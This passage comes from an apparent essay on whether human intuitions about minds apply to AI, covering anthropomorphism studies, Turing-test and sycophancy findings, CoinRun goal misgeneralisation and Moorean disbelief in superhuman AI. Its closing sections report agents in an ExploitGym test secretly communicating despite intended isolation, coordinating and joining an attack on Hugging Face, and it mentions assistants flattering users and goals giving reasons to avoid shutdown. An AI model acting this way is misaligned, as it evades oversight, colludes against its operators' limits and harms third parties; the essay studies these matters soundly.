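| God | From memory | 45% |
| God, after questions about one's own beliefs | From memory | 55% |
| Uncomp | From memory | 60% |
| Superman | With the text | 46% |
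| God, "radically different from a human" | With the text | 56% |
| God | With the text | 62% |
| God, after rating his properties | With the text | 77% |
| Three invented beings, with their descriptions to hand | With the text | 92% |

Telling people to think of God as radically different from a human did not reduce their errors, but letting them consult a description of an invented being nearly eliminated them. Barrett and Keil conclude that people find it very hard not to treat such agents as human, but can avoid doing so if they keep the relevant differences in mind.

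Westh (2011), in *Anthropomorphism in god concepts*, attributes readers' errors to the wording of the stories. One story says that God helped the boy "before long", *though* he was answering another prayer. This wording makes sense only if answering one prayer would normally delay the next, so a reader who infers that God was busy has understood the sentence. Westh also points out that people made these errors even with plenty of time and the text in front of them, so hurry can't be the main cause. He proposes repeating the experiment with the suggestive words removed.

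In *The Embodied God*, Barlev, Mermelstein and colleagues (2019) asked Christians to mark single statements as true or false according to Christian teaching. That teaching agrees with what we would assume about a person on some statements, such as "God has beliefs that are true", and conflicts with it on others, such as "All beliefs God has are true". In a small replication with 19 students, accuracy on statements about God's mind was 96.5 per cent when the two agreed and 87.9 per cent when they conflicted. For statements about God's body and location, it was 94.9 and 90.0 per cent. In another experiment, the disadvantage disappeared when the researchers replaced "God" with "my priest", so the conflicting statements weren't simply harder to read.

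This is better evidence that people start from a human model, but the effect is much smaller than in the stories. Westh may be right about much of the original result. People who answer one question at a time mostly get their own doctrine right.

Practice doesn't seem to remove the intuitions that remain. Psychonomic Society's *God is human-like* describes an earlier study by the same group with participants aged 18 to 87, most of them Roman Catholics. They were 7 per cent less accurate when intuition and doctrine conflicted, and the gap was as large among older participants as among younger ones. All three participants who had master's degrees in theology and had taught religion were slower on the conflicting statements. The physical scientists who accepted false claims about purpose in nature under time pressure showed a similar pattern.

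None of these experiments can show that people are wrong about God, because nobody can check their answers against God's actual behaviour. The Uncomp experiment avoids this problem because Barrett and Keil stipulated what Uncomp was like, but it tested 15 students and used the wording that Westh criticises.

### Seeing a mind in a chatbot

Chatbots exist, so researchers can test at least some judgements about them, but not judgements about whether they have experiences. In a study published in 2024, Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming had 300 American adults rate how capable ChatGPT was of having experiences, on a scale from 1 to 100. About two-thirds gave a rating above 1. Someone who chose 5 may only have been unsure, but news reports took the result to mean that most people think ChatGPT is conscious. People who used ChatGPT more often gave it higher ratings.

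A 2025 survey by Noemi Dreksler, Lucius Caviola and colleagues avoids some of this ambiguity by asking for probabilities. The median member of the American public gave a 5 per cent chance that an AI system with subjective experience existed by 2024, and the median AI researcher gave 1 per cent. For 2034, the figures were 30 and 25 per cent. Most respondents therefore thought it unlikely that conscious AI already existed, but didn't rule it out. Without an agreed test for subjective experience, nobody can say how many of them were mistaken.

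It is easier to test whether people can tell a chatbot from a human. In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran a version of Alan Turing's test in which an interrogator exchanged typed messages with a human and a program side by side for five minutes, then decided which was which. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, instructed to play a shy young person who knew internet slang, was judged to be the human in 73 per cent of its rounds. The figure was 36 per cent without those instructions, and 23 per cent for ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s.

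Interrogators took the program for the human 73 per cent of the time. If they had been unable to tell the two apart, the figure would have been about 50 per cent, so they were picking up real differences but reading them the wrong way round. We would expect this kind of shared, confident mistake from a faculty responding to something outside its range. The large effect of the program's instructions suggests that the interrogators were judging by style. Until recently, anyone who chatted in a relaxed, slangy way was human, so nobody had any reason to look for a better sign.

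In 2023, Maurice Jakesch, Jeffrey Hancock and Mor Naaman found that the 4,600 participants in their experiments were close to chance at telling AI-written personal profiles from human ones. Participants took the word "I", contractions and mentions of family as signs of a human author, but a program can easily use all three more often than a person would.

But people can get much better at telling AI writing from human writing. In 2025 Jenna Russell, Marzena Karpinska and Mohit Iyyer gave 300 articles to five people who often used chatbots for writing. Their majority verdict was wrong on only one article. They noticed vocabulary typical of AI, as well as qualities such as formality and a lack of originality. They had acquired this skill within a few years at most, so practice can quickly shift this limit on judging minds. They would have to keep practising, though, because companies keep changing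 how their chatbots write.

### Guessing what a model can do

Even people who know they are using a machine can misjudge what it can do, and this may matter more in practice. Colombatto, Fleming and the philosopher Jonathan Birch reported in 2025 that people were more willing to take a chatbot's advice if they thought it was intelligent, but not if they thought it had experiences.

People can infer a lot about what another person knows from a few answers. Someone who can solve a university physics problem can almost certainly do long division, because learning the physics requires arithmetic. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people extend this reasoning to language models. Each participant estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could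 revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements, with questions from 79 tasks in subjects such as mathematics, law and literature.

For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't revise their estimate. When they did, their revisions followed patterns that a small language model could predict. Vafa and colleagues compared these patterns with the real abilities of several models. Larger models matched people's expectations better when mistakes did little harm, but when mistakes did serious harm, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse on the questions people chose to give them, because a few good answers had made people overconfident.

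A more capable model can give worse results if people trust it with tasks it can't do. In an example from Vafa and colleagues, model A can do only arithmetic. Model B can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but it fails at single-variable calculus, which people normally learn first. A user correctly gives A only arithmetic, but after seeing B solve a hard problem, she trusts it with all three subjects. If she asks B equally many questions in each subject, it gets two-thirds of them right, while A gets all of its questions right.

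How much this matters depends on the price of a mistake. Suppose that a correct answer is worth 1 and a wrong one loses c. If p is the probability that the model is right, using it is worthwhile when

p − c(1 − p) > 0, or p > c/(1 + c)

If a right answer from a model gains the user one point and a wrong answer loses her nine, relying on the model helps her only if it is right more than 90 per cent of the time. If she thinks it is right 95 per cent of the time, she expects to gain half a point per question. If it is actually right 80 per cent of the time, she loses one point per question on average.

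The participants in this survey judged an unnamed model from a single answer, so they had less to go on than a regular user. GPT-4 is also several generations old, and newer models make fewer of its mistakes but have different weaknesses. A user who has learned where one model fails may therefore have to start again with the next. Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trained intuition include an environment that stays regular long enough for people to learn it.

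Later experiments suggest why people misjudge AI. In *Human Learning about AI*, Bnaya Dreyfuss and Raphaël Raux find that people judge a system by how hard a task would be for a human. They conclude that it is bad at most things if it fails an easy task, and good at most things if it succeeds at a hard one. These inferences are sound for a schoolchild, but a machine that fails an easy puzzle may still be excellent at harder ones, so people can also miss out by trusting it too little. In a field experiment with a chatbot that gave parenting advice, parents lost trust when its wrong answers were unlike a human's, even though those answers were no less useful than more human-sounding wrong ones.

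Experts can misjudge a tool after using it for weeks. In early 2025, the research organisation METR ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers and 246 real tasks, and decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20 per cent. In fact, they took 19 per cent longer when they were allowed to use it. Today's tools are much better, so the slowdown is probably out of date. The programmers' misjudgement is more worrying, because they knew the work well and only a randomised trial revealed the error.

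### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett offers the best defence of treating machines as if they had minds. He distinguishes three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, we use its physical make-up and the laws of nature. From the design stance, we assume that it will work as designed, so we can predict, without opening an alarm clock, that it will ring at seven. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, given its purpose, and predict that it will do whatever would best serve those wants if those beliefs were true.

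Someone playing a chess computer could in principle predict its moves from the voltages in its circuits, but the game would be over long before she finished. If she assumes that it knows the rules and wants to win, she can predict at once that it will take an undefended queen, without knowing what the computer is made of or how its program works.

For Dennett, a system really has beliefs and desires if treating it as having them predicts its behaviour reliably and in detail. This explains why Basil Fawlty is wrong to treat his car as if it wanted to annoy him. That assumption doesn't help him predict what the car will do, and a mechanic using the design stance would do far better.

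Other philosophers think that success at prediction isn't enough. In 1981 Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible stretch of conversation and looks up the next one. Its replies would be as easy to predict from the intentional stance as a person's, but Block thinks it would have no more intelligence than a toaster. Nobody could build it, because there are far too many possible conversations, so Dennett can answer that any real system that converses so well must have something more interesting inside than stored replies. That seems a fair answer about beliefs, but it doesn't settle whether a system feels anything, which is what Colombatto and Fleming asked about.

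If Dennett is right, people aren't making a mistake when they say that a chatbot "knows" the capital of Peru or "is trying" to finish a piece of code, as long as talking that way helps them predict what it will do. This weakens any version of the mesocosm thesis in which intuitive psychology fails whenever the other party isn't human. Hebb's research on chimpanzees is also evidence against that version.

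The intentional stance doesn't tell people which beliefs and aims to attribute to a system, however. Dennett says to work these out from the system's situation and purpose, but people mostly skip this step with each other by assuming that others are much like themselves. When they take the same shortcut with a language model, they expect it to have the same strengths and weaknesses as a student, which is the mistake Dreyfuss and Raux describe. They can avoid this mistake and keep the intentional stance by using tests to find out what the model can do.

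### Misreading aims

Aims are harder to test than abilities, because different aims can lead to the same behaviour for a long time. In a study published in 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a program to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In the training levels, the coin was always at the far right. The program became very good at the game, and someone watching would have said that it wanted the coin. When the researchers put the coin in other places, the program often ran past it to the right-hand end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles skilfully.

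Watching more of the original levels would not have helped, because a program whose goal was the coin would have played them the same way as one whose goal was to reach the end. Observers could have predicted the program's moves accurately during training and still been wrong about its goal. They would have been right about its abilities, which remained after the change.

People can also misread a chatbot's praise of their work. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues reported that several leading assistants gave more positive feedback on a text when users said they liked it, and more negative feedback when users said they didn't. Developers had trained these assistants partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people often give higher ratings to answers that agree with them. A writer who reads the praise as she would a friend's overlooks this and assumes that the assistant is trying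 to tell her how good her essay is. She can test whether her own attitude affects the feedback by submitting the same essay twice, once as her own and once as the work of someone she dislikes.

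## Does the thesis discredit intuitive disbelief about superhuman AI?

Many people reject the arguments about superhuman AI because they find the conclusions absurd. Philosophers call this Moorean reasoning, after G. E. Moore, and many of them think it is often sound. But if human intuition about minds has a limited range, and our ancestors never encountered a machine smarter than the best humans, the feeling of absurdity might be very weak evidence against these conclusions.

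### Moore's pencil

In the winter of 1910–11 Moore lectured on David Hume's account of knowledge, which seemed to imply that nobody can know that any material object exists. Moore replied that he did know that the pencil in front of him existed. He couldn't have known this if Hume's principles were true, so at least one of them must be false. He could conclude this without identifying the false principle, because he was more certain that the pencil existed than that Hume's principles were true.

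A valid argument shows only that its premises can't all be true if its conclusion is false. It doesn't tell anyone which belief to give up. If premises P1 to Pn together imply a conclusion C, a consistent person's probabilities must satisfy

Pr(C) ≥ 1 − [(1 − Pr(P1)) + … + (1 − Pr(Pn))]

Someone who is 95 per cent sure of each of five premises must therefore give the conclusion a probability of at least 75 per cent. Someone who gives the conclusion only 1 per cent must have doubts about the five premises that add up to at least 99 points, or about 20 points each on average. So a Moorean can spread the doubt across the premises without saying which one is false, but the total doubt must be large.

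Thomas Kelly asked in 2005 whether a sceptic could ever win against this kind of reasoning. Susanna Rinard, in *Why Philosophy Can Overturn Common Sense*, attributes to him the view that when a general principle conflicts with a judgement about a particular case, we should give up the principle. For example, the stopped clock case led most philosophers to give up the principle that a true belief held for a good reason is always knowledge.

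Rinard disagrees with Kelly. Science has overturned common sense many times, and she argues that scientific arguments always rely on some philosophical assumptions. When a scientific argument overturns a common-sense belief, those assumptions must deserve more confidence than that belief. A purely philosophical argument with equally good premises could therefore overturn common sense too. Pickavance (2011), in *Skeptics Can Win (But Almost Never Will)*, also argues that Kelly's criticism of scepticism fails.

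### The same reasoning about AI

Riley Harris explains one well-known argument for an extreme conclusion in *Summary: Against the singularity hypothesis*. People might invent an AI system that can improve itself. Each improvement would better equip it to make the next, and after many rounds, perhaps very quickly, it could be much smarter than the average human. If its goals conflicted with ours and nobody could stop it, humans could lose control of their future. A Moorean answers that this conclusion is absurd, so some premise is false.

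The programmer Maciej Cegłowski comes close to this in Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk subtitled "The Idea That Eats Smart People". He imagines strangers in robes who have an apparently unanswerable argument that a UFO is coming. A listener could examine the argument on its merits, but everything in her experience tells her she is dealing with a cult. Cegłowski also criticises the AI argument's premises one by one, so his case doesn't depend on the comparison. The journalist John Horgan was blunter in introducing his Scientific American interview, *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*. He counted Yudkowsky among the smart people whose beliefs Horgan finds "preposterous", along with a geneticist who believes that Jesus rose from the dead.

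Moore was in a better position than people who intuitively disbelieve in superhuman AI. He could see his pencil, and human eyes and hands are good at dealing with things like pencils. Kelly's defence also favours judgements about particular cases, whereas disbelief in superhuman AI is a prediction about a kind of thing that nobody has seen. That disbelief may still be right, but it doesn't warrant the certainty Moore had about his pencil.

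### The reply in premises

A defender of the mesocosm thesis can turn this difference into an argument:

1. A feeling that a conclusion is absurd counts against the conclusion only if people would be less likely to have the feeling if the conclusion were true.
2. Selection and experience fitted people's sense of what minds can do to humans and some animals.
3. Superhuman AI lies outside that range.
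4. So the origin of the feeling gives no reason to think that people would lack it if the conclusion were true.
5. Nothing else, such as practice with feedback, makes the feeling reliable here.
6. So the feeling is no evidence against the conclusion, and someone who has only the feeling has no reason to reject a premise.

The argument gives a reason to distrust intuitive disbelief about superhuman AI, but no reason to think that the conclusion people disbelieve is true. It also doesn't cast doubt on Moore's certainty that his pencil exists, since a pencil is within the range that human intuition evolved to handle.

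### Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Carlsmith

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), who has long warned that superhuman AI could be catastrophic, wrote the best-known evolutionary version of the argument in a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He first argues that people are very alike. If an adaptation needed ten genes and each was present in half the population, only one person in 1,024 would have all ten. Selection can't build much on an adaptation that so rarely works, so complex adaptations end up nearly universal within a species. People therefore share most of their mental mechanisms, but they mainly notice the differences, just as anthropologists don't bother to report that a tribe breathes air.

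Yudkowsky argues that humans evolved to predict other humans, in a world where "every powerful intelligence you met would be a fellow human". He mainly criticizes the assumption that an AI would think and feel as people do. That assumption can make people too calm, but it can also make them too frightened, for instance if they expect a machine to rebel because it resents taking orders.

His essay *My Childhood Role Model* is more directly about disbelief. The scale of intelligence seems to run from the village idiot to Einstein. Yudkowsky calls this view "parochial", because people deal socially only with human minds. He draws a longer scale on which a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein are all near the low end. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom likewise says that a dumb person and a clever one seem far apart only from an "anthropocentric perspective".

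This is a good answer to anyone who thinks nothing could be much cleverer than Einstein. But it doesn't show that machines will pass quickly from one end of the human range to the other, since two minds can be similar even if it is very hard to turn one into the other. In chess, a program first played in human tournaments in 1967, and it took another thirty years for one to win a match against the world champion.

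In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes his own intuitive disbelief. When he first worked on the subject, he accepted the arguments intellectually but intuitively expected normality. He couldn't imagine how an AI would kill anybody, and when he asked someone at the office, the answer was "whirling knives". At the time, he thought his intuition might reflect something his explicit reasoning had missed.

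He now gives his gut feelings less weight, partly because things he already expected have surprised him. In 2022, a friend told him that intelligent agents would soon be living in simulations, and he didn't doubt it. In April 2023, he saw a paper in which 25 artificial agents in a simulated town organised a Valentine's Day party, and he felt more inclined to believe that he lives in a simulation too. Yet even before then, he would have said that he was very likely to see such a paper some day.

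The same problem affected his published estimate. In 2021 he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI by 2070 at 5 per cent, and the chance that sufficiently advanced systems would exist by then at 65 per cent. Dividing the first figure by the second gives just under 8 per cent, which implied that once such systems existed, he would be about 92 per cent confident that humanity would be all right. But when he imagined facing them, he expected to be much more frightened than that. He soon more than doubled his estimate of the risk.

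Carlsmith warns readers not to dismiss their gut feelings entirely. Feelings can also be wrong when an event is close, and someone with a phobia of flying shouldn't raise her estimate of a crash now just because she knows she will panic on the plane. He explains the gut's failures by comparing them with those of young men who go to war knowing in the abstract that it will be horrible, and he doesn't appeal to evolution.

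Carlsmith's essay names neither Vollmer nor Dawkins. Yudkowsky draws on the evolutionary psychology of Tooby and Cosmides, and Bostrom took the comparison with Einstein from Yudkowsky. These writers seem to have come to distrust intuition by a different route, so their agreement lends the mesocosm thesis some support, but they don't test it.

### Distrust in both directions

If intuitions about superhuman minds are worthless, that also weakens the case for the extreme conclusions, because people who believe them rely on such intuitions too. They may find it obvious that intelligence is a single quantity that can keep rising, or that a very intelligent system would pursue a goal single-mindedly, but their ancestors never met a mind like that either.

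For example, *An anthropomorphic AI dilemma* argues that if an AI worked much as humans do, developers could make it far more capable with fairly simple changes, such as giving it room for more ideas, because ideas combine with one another. A thousand ideas can form 499,500 pairs, and two thousand can form 1,999,000, about four times as many. The arithmetic is right, but we can't tell from it how many of the new pairs would be useful. Someone who expects many to be useful is probably extrapolating from how human ideas combine to a mind unlike any human's.

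Believers can reply that some of their premises need much less intuition. One example is enough to show that a skilful system can have a different aim from the one its makers intended, and the program that ran past the coin in CoinRun is such an example. Bostrom also argues that agents with very different goals would have reason to seek some of the same things as means to those goals. For instance, an agent can't do much for any goal once it is switched off, so almost any goal gives it a reason to avoid that. This follows fairly directly from what pursuing a goal means. But experiments, not intuition, have to show whether real AI systems pursue goals in this way, and how far they would go.

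So the objection undermines much of the believers' confidence, but it doesn't restore the Moorean's confidence. A sceptic who rejects a premise because it rests on an intuition about alien minds has accepted that such intuitions are poor evidence, so she can't then appeal to her own feeling that the conclusion is absurd.

### What would replace intuition?

In physics, people gave up intuitions because they had measurements and a tested theory that predicted those measurements. Cegłowski recalls in his talk that before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, physicists had to ask whether the explosion could set fire to the atmosphere. Two nitrogen nuclei can fuse into magnesium and a helium nucleus, releasing 17.7 million electronvolts. If this energy heated enough of the surrounding nitrogen to make it fuse too, the reaction would spread.

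Nobody had reliable intuitions about a fireball that hot, so neither "that's absurd" nor "that sounds dangerous" was strong evidence. But physicists had measured how nuclei behave and knew how hot gas radiates energy, so they could calculate that the fireball would lose energy faster than the reaction could supply it.

The nearest thing in AI is probably a scaling law. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that a language model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, falls in a regular way as developers use more computation to train it:

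L ∝ C^(−0.05)

where L is the loss and C is the amount of computation, provided the model's size and data grow along with it. Ten times the computation multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, so the loss falls by 11 per cent. This is a real prediction, and developers have relied on it when planning expensive training runs. But it predicts loss, and nobody has a comparable law that says what a system with 11 per cent less loss could do in a laboratory or a parliament, or what it would try to do.

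Some believers have also made their view difficult to test. Carlsmith overheard one of them say in 2018 that he would accept empirical arguments for concern but "only a priori arguments for comfort". Carlsmith objects that if a worrying experiment would raise someone's fear, then a search that finds nothing worrying has to lower it, at least a little. *Alignment, Goals, and The Gut-Head Gap*, which discusses Carlsmith's essay in an interlude, calls for accounts that connect the arguments to what we might expect to observe. That seems the right thing to ask of a theory meant to replace intuition.

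The lack of a tested theory about superhuman AI is no reason to rely on intuition instead. An engineer's strong feeling about buried nuclear waste is no more reliable when nobody has a model of the rock. People who have neither a reliable intuition nor a tested theory should be unsure, and should look for evidence on smaller questions they can test.

### Disbelief with a record behind it

Premise 5 of the reply, that nothing else supports the disbelief, is false of many sceptics. Some disbelieve because of how similar predictions and technologies have turned out. The mesocosm thesis doesn't discredit this evidence, because people can reason from past outcomes without an intuitive grasp of the subject, just as an actuary can estimate deaths in a city of ten million without having any feel for ten million people.

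Thorstad (2024) argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the claim about rapid self-improvement rests on growth assumptions that its defenders haven't supported well enough. One of his reasons is that good ideas tend to become harder to find. For example, doubling the number of transistors on a chip at the same pace took about 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s.

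The outcome depends heavily on the growth assumption. If each round of self-improvement made a system 10 per cent more capable, on some scale where that makes sense, then after 50 rounds it would be about 117 times as capable as at the start. If each gain were instead half the one before (10 per cent, then 5, then 2.5, and so on), the system would never get more than about 21 per cent above its starting point.

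People are bad at judging compound growth, so a reader may wrongly dismiss the figure of 117 as impossible. But knowing about this bias doesn't help her judge whether the gains would stay at 10 per cent or shrink. Thorstad's objection is about that question, and he supports it with evidence about research rather than intuition about minds.

In an interview, Into AI Safety's *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, Thorstad also sees a pattern shared by arguments for the singularity and other claims made by longtermists, who give great moral weight to the far future. If similar arguments have often failed, that is a fair reason to be wary of the next one. Cegłowski's cult example works the same way. A listener distrusts the people in robes because she knows how such prophecies have usually turned out, so her distrust rests on a track record even though she experiences it as a feeling.

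In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) take their evidence from the history of technology. They call AI "normal" in the way that electricity and the internet are normal, so they allow that it may transform society, but they reject treating it as something like a separate species. In slides for a talk on the paper, Narayanan distinguishes the invention of a method from the products people build with it, their early adoption, and the slower adaptation of people and institutions. Factories, for instance, took about forty years after the first power stations to benefit much from electricity, because owners had to rearrange the buildings and the work.

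Narayanan and Kapoor's September 2025 follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, says that rival worldviews about AI can contradict each other even though each seems obviously true to the people who hold it. Sceptics, too, therefore have good reason not to treat obviousness as evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor were also puzzled that interest in their essay rose after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people. They ask how reliable someone's evidence can have been if one product changes their view of where AI is heading. Carlsmith makes almost the same complaint about people who became much more worried after trying GPT-4.

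A 2026 reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, suggests that the original essay is popular "primarily because people would like it to be true". The writer admits to wanting this too. This is another undercutting argument, but it attributes the belief to hope rather than evolution. It may explain why some readers liked the essay, but it doesn't weaken the essay's historical evidence, such as how long factories took to adopt electric motors.

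Records have limits of their own. Suppose that someone lists 20 earlier technologies as important as electricity and finds that people lost control of none of them. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way to estimate the chance of something that has happened k times in n trials, gives

(k + 1)/(n + 2) = 1/22

or about 4.5 per cent for the next technology. The rule assumes that the cases are alike and that nobody knew anything about the chance beforehand, so the figure is only a rough guide. Still, it shows that a short list of precedents can justify thinking that something is unlikely, but can't by itself justify treating it as nearly impossible.

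Records also go out of date. In September 2026, OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, its AI could work under human direction to complete well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This removes much of the support for disbelief based on machines never having done research, but much less of the support for disbelief based on how slowly institutions change.

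### A mind, a machine or an industry

According to premise 3 of the reply, superhuman AI lies outside the range. Whether it does depends on how we describe it, as with the frog's pellet. If we call it a mind, it is far from the humans and animals that people learned to judge. If we call it a machine, it belongs with mills and clocks, which people have built and repaired for centuries. If we call it an industry of companies, data centres and customers, economists have plenty of records of similar industries. A believer can therefore dismiss a sceptic's disbelief by calling AI a mind, while the sceptic can defend it by calling AI a machine or an industry.

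Thinking of an AI as a machine can mislead people as badly as thinking of it as a mind. *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, an online supplement to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, discusses the chess champion Garry Kasparov, who expected a computer to play in a way that felt mechanical. Its guess is that he, like most people, sorted the world into living things and mere objects because that division mattered so much to human ancestors. The evolutionary explanation is speculative, but the mistake is easy to recognise. People can't predict how a machine that forms plans will behave from their experience with clocks.

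Narayanan and Kapoor would say that calling AI a species brings in unsupported expectations, and they have a point. But their own description of AI can't settle every question either. The history of electrification is good evidence about how fast hospitals will adopt a new tool, though not about how a technology with aims would behave, because electricity has none.

People can at least check whether their disbelief depends on how a claim is worded. Someone might laugh at the idea that a superhuman mind will take control of the economy, but find it fairly plausible that automated companies will gradually make most economic decisions, with nobody able to reverse this. The two claims overlap a great deal, though they aren't identical. If their disbelief disappears when the wording changes, it was mostly a reaction to the word "mind" and poor evidence about what will happen to the economy.

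### How much of the disbelief survives

Bayes's rule makes it possible to say what someone loses when the feeling of absurdity stops counting. In terms of odds,

odds after the feeling = odds before it × Pr(feeling if true) / Pr(feeling if false)

Suppose someone gives an extreme conclusion about AI a 10 per cent chance, or odds of 1 to 9, based on track records and doubts about particular premises. She also finds the conclusion absurd, and thinks she would be ten times as likely to feel this way if it were false as if it were true. That lowers the odds to 1 to 90, or about 1.1 per cent. If the mesocosm reply is right, she would be just as likely to have the feeling either way, so it isn't evidence against the conclusion and she should go back to 10 per cent.

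If the reply only partly convinces her, and she now thinks the feeling is twice as likely if the conclusion is false as if it is true, she should end up at about 5 per cent. The reply doesn't take her above 10 per cent in either case. She keeps everything she believed because of track records and weak premises, and loses only the extra confidence that came from the feeling. Someone whose only evidence was the feeling should suspend judgement rather than accept the conclusion.

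The reply therefore matters most to people whose disbelief is extreme. Carlsmith mentions that Thorstad once put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.00002 per cent, or one in five million. (Thorstad later called this figure too generous, and doubts that such estimates make good methodological sense.) If a catastrophe requires five things to happen in turn, the figure implies that each has an average chance of less than 5 per cent, even once the earlier ones have happened. Someone might have good arguments for being so doubtful at every step, but a sense of absurdity isn't enough to justify it.

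Carlsmith offers a way to check such figures that doesn't depend on evolution. A consistent person's probability today must equal the average of the probabilities she expects to hold later. If her probability is p and there is a chance q that it will rise to k times p, those futures alone contribute qkp to the average. This can't be more than p, so q can't be more than 1/k. Someone at 0.1 per cent who admits that an impressive new system would move her to 5 per cent must therefore think she has at most a 2 per cent chance of ever seeing one. If she thinks such a system is quite likely, her present figure is too low by her own standards. The same rule applies to people who are almost certain of disaster. If they are at 99.99 per cent, they must think there is at most a 1 per cent chance that they will ever drop to 99 per cent.

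## Which judgements about superhuman AI fall outside the range?

Someone who imagines an AI system taking over an economy makes several intuitive judgements at once, about how fast the system works, how many copies are running, how quickly it improves, what it can do, what it wants, and what would happen to wages and factories. Evolution and experience prepared her much better for some of these judgements than for others. Premise 3 of the reply to the Moorean leaves out these differences, because it treats superhuman AI as a single thing that lies either inside or outside the range of human intuition.

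Most of the evidence comes from programs that are superhuman at one task, such as chess, or from AI agents, which carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves. It applies to superhuman AI only to the extent that superhuman AI would resemble these systems.

### Speed

AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, which reproduces a passage by Bostrom, compares a neuron's peak speed of about 200 hertz with a microprocessor's 2 gigahertz, a ratio of about one to ten million. A neuron can therefore fire at most about once every five thousandths of a second, while the processor completes a cycle in half a billionth of a second.

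Estimates of how much faster an AI could think than a human differ widely. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, considers the possibility that one neural firing does the work of a thousand transistor operations. At a billion operations a second against a hundred firings, the electronics would still be 10,000 times faster. Bostrom says elsewhere that an artificial neuron can run a million times faster than a biological one. At that rate, a year's thinking would take about half a minute.

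*Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* gives a reason to doubt all such ratios. Language models work by multiplying large grids of numbers. On the A100, a chip made for this purpose, even the smallest multiplication takes about 4.5 microseconds, which is more than 6,000 clock cycles, and one that makes good use of the chip takes at least 100 microseconds. A model has to do many of these in sequence. If it does 300 at 100 microseconds each, one pass through the model takes 30 milliseconds, long enough for a neuron to fire six times. A brain and a model may get very different amounts done in that time, so we can't calculate a ratio of thinking speeds from the hardware.

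Timing whole jobs is more useful. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than human experts on the tasks they complete successfully, largely because they take fewer actions. People who have worked with a very quick colleague can imagine that difference. Nobody can intuitively grasp a colleague a million times faster, but arithmetic can replace intuition here if someone has measured the right ratio.

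### Number

In July 2026, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents a test called ExploitGym, in which each had to break into some software and retrieve a string of data as proof. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report by METR and Redwood Research, found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated through a shared store of software packages. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, and around 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

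Nobody knows 1,200 people well, whatever the true value of Dunbar's number, and no member of a group that size could keep track of all 719,400 possible pairs. But 1,200 is within the range Dunbar gave for tribes, and many people have worked for an organisation that large. They manage without knowing everyone because organisations have structure.

The agents found a similar solution, much of which a human manager would find familiar. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes how the agent that created the main message board handed its work to a successor with a larger computing budget, which assigned jobs to the others. Wijk and colleagues estimate that the successor sent about 10 per cent of all assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents they picked at random, 9 had received work from it, directly or through other agents.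 The agents also developed signals such as HOLD and VETO to coordinate their work.

She would be less prepared for the pace. Within a few hours of the first message, over 50 agents had found the board and sent more than a thousand messages. Reading all 70,000 messages and files at 30 seconds each would take about 73 eight-hour days. The investigators had six days at OpenAI, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable", and used roughly $400,000 in AI model credits. Even after the event, people needed an instrument to judge what this group had done, as they do to study atoms and distant galaxies.

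People have also never been able to copy a trained worker. Bostrom points out that each new copy of an AI can start with all the knowledge its predecessors accumulated. A manager who feels that a company can't double its skilled staff overnight is right about people, because they take years to train, but a copy of a trained AI doesn't need that time.

Some of the agents deliberately ended their own runs to give the group information about how the test worked. The comparison an observer will probably make, to soldiers who die for their comrades, is a poor guide to how readily agents would do it again, because nobody knows whether the end of a run matters to an agent in anything like the way death matters to a soldier.

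### Growth

People underestimate exponential growth even in familiar settings, as the experiments with duckweed and epidemics showed. To illustrate, suppose that a quantity starts at 1 and doubles every four months. Someone who adds the first step's gain each time, instead of doubling, will be badly wrong within three years:

| Time | Doubling every four months | Adding the first gain each time |
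|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 |
| 1 year | 8 | 4 |
| 2 years | 64 | 7 |
| 3 years | 512 | 10 |

The four-month doubling time in this illustration is close to a real measurement. METR estimates how long each task in a large collection takes a human expert. An agent's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the horizon of leading models had doubled every four months. From 2019 to early 2025, the doubling time was about seven months, which would give only a 35-fold increase in three years.

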